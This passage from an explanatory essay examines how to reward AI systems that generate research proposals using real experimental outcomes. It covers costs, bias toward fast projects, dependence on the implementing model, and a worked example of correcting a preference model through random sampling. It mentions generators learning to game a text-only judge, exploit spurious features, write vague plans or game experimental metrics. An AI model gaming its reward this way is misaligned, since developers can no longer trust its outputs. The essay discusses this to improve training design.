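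Measured results are a better label than citations because they don't depend on how well a paper reads. But the judge still sees only text, so a generator could learn to write proposals that look likely to succeed. The tests by Wen and Mule don't rule this out. In both studies, language models had summarised the methods, which probably removed much of the original style, and neither team tested its judge on proposals from a generator trained to exploit it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may still rely on spurious features.

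Newer models can predict some results without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five models proposed changes to machine-learning programs, along with the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether performance would improve or worsen 82% of the time, but its predictions explained only about half of the variation in how much performance changed. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help choose which experiments to run but can't replace the experiments.

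### Where results are too slow, too expensive or missing

Si and colleagues paid researchers about $2,660 per project to carry out the ideas ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus). At that rate, carrying out the 32,000 ideas from one pass through Tong and colleagues' seed papers would cost about $85 million. Each researcher also had three months to finish. If every training step took that long, 100 steps would take 25 years.

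Automated experiments are faster but still take a lot of compute. On the training-speed problem, each idea could use eight GPUs for 25 minutes. With 128 ideas per step and 68 steps, that single problem could take up to 29,000 GPU-hours.

In many fields, no quick experiment exists. A 25-minute computer experiment can't show whether a cancer treatment helps patients live longer, and even the tumour study needs doctors to re-measure 500 scans. A developer who rewards only quick results will push the generator towards short projects with a number to improve. Lu and colleagues' selection of papers illustrates this bias. From 124,816 papers, they removed those that mainly contributed theory, datasets, benchmarks or a single finding, and favoured those that needed little computing.

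Improvements in a small experiment may also disappear at a larger scale, as Si and colleagues acknowledge. Falck, Sabri and colleagues argue more broadly in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) that innovations found by optimising benchmark scores tend not to generalise. They instead trained an agent to reproduce figures from papers, often with scaled-down experiments. No single number measures success, so a language model grades the work against a rubric. This grader can inspect and rerun the code, which should make it harder to fool than a judge that reads only a proposal, but the reward still depends on its judgment.

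Results also depend on which model carries out the plan. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet coded its own ideas for the mathematics problem, 84% ran successfully, but only 42% did when GPT-5 coded the same ideas. A generator trained with GPT-5 as its programmer would learn to avoid ideas that GPT-5 can't code. The programmer matters less when the ideas are precise and the task is small. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result both times. Some of the exceptions were open-ended ideas that left important choices to the programmer.

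A skilled researcher can also make a vague proposal succeed by supplying the missing method. This happened once in the human study, and Si and colleagues excluded the project. Rewarding such successes in training could encourage vagueness, as neutral rewriting could, so a developer should reject plans that leave out the method. A generator can also learn to game experimental metrics.

### Carrying out one proposal in twenty

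A developer who can't afford to test every proposal can test a small share and use the results to correct the preference model. Suppose a generator writes 2,000 proposals, and the budget covers 5% of them, or 100. Strong proposals succeed 40% of the time and weak ones 12%. The preference model gives 1 point for strong research and 2 points for a fashionable label, which has no effect on success. The developer doesn't know any of this, and carries out 25 proposals at each score:

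| Preference score | Fashionable label | Proposals written | Carried out | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 500 | 25 | 3 |
| 1 | No | 500 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 500 | 25 | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | 500 | 25 | 10 |

These results fit the equation

success rate = 0.12 + 0.28 × score − 0.56 × label

where label is 1 if the proposal has a fashionable label and 0 if it doesn't. Each point of the score goes with a 28-percentage-point higher success rate, but a labelled proposal does 56 points worse than an unlabelled one with the same score would. The label therefore inflates the score by 0.56/0.28 = 2 points. Once the developer subtracts 2 points from every labelled proposal, all the strong proposals score 1 and all the weak ones score 0.

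If the developer had carried out only the 100 highest-scoring proposals, all would have scored 3 and had a fashionable label. About 40 would have succeeded, which might have looked like evidence that the preference model works. The developer would not have discovered that the unlabelled proposals that scored 1 were just as good, or that the labelled ones that scored 2 were much worse. The weak correlations in the human study suggest that good proposals could also end up near the bottom of a real preference ranking.

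The developer can sample higher-scoring proposals at a different rate from lower-scoring ones, as long as the choice within each group is random. For example, carrying out 8% of the higher-scoring half and 2% of the lower-scoring half would still mean carrying out 100 proposals. To estimate the success rate for all 2,000, the developer would count each result from the higher half 12.5 times and each from the lower half 50 times.

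A hundred results give only a rough correction. The 0.56 estimate has a standard error of about 0.19, so the developer could be confident that the label's bonus is undeserved, but not of its exact size. The equation also corrects only for features the developer has recorded. Retraining the preference model on the results could correct for others, but 100 results are few compared with the 6,000 pairs Wen and colleagues used.

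Each round of training changes the generator, so the developer would also need a new sample after each round. At the human study's rates, each sample of 100 would cost about $266,000.
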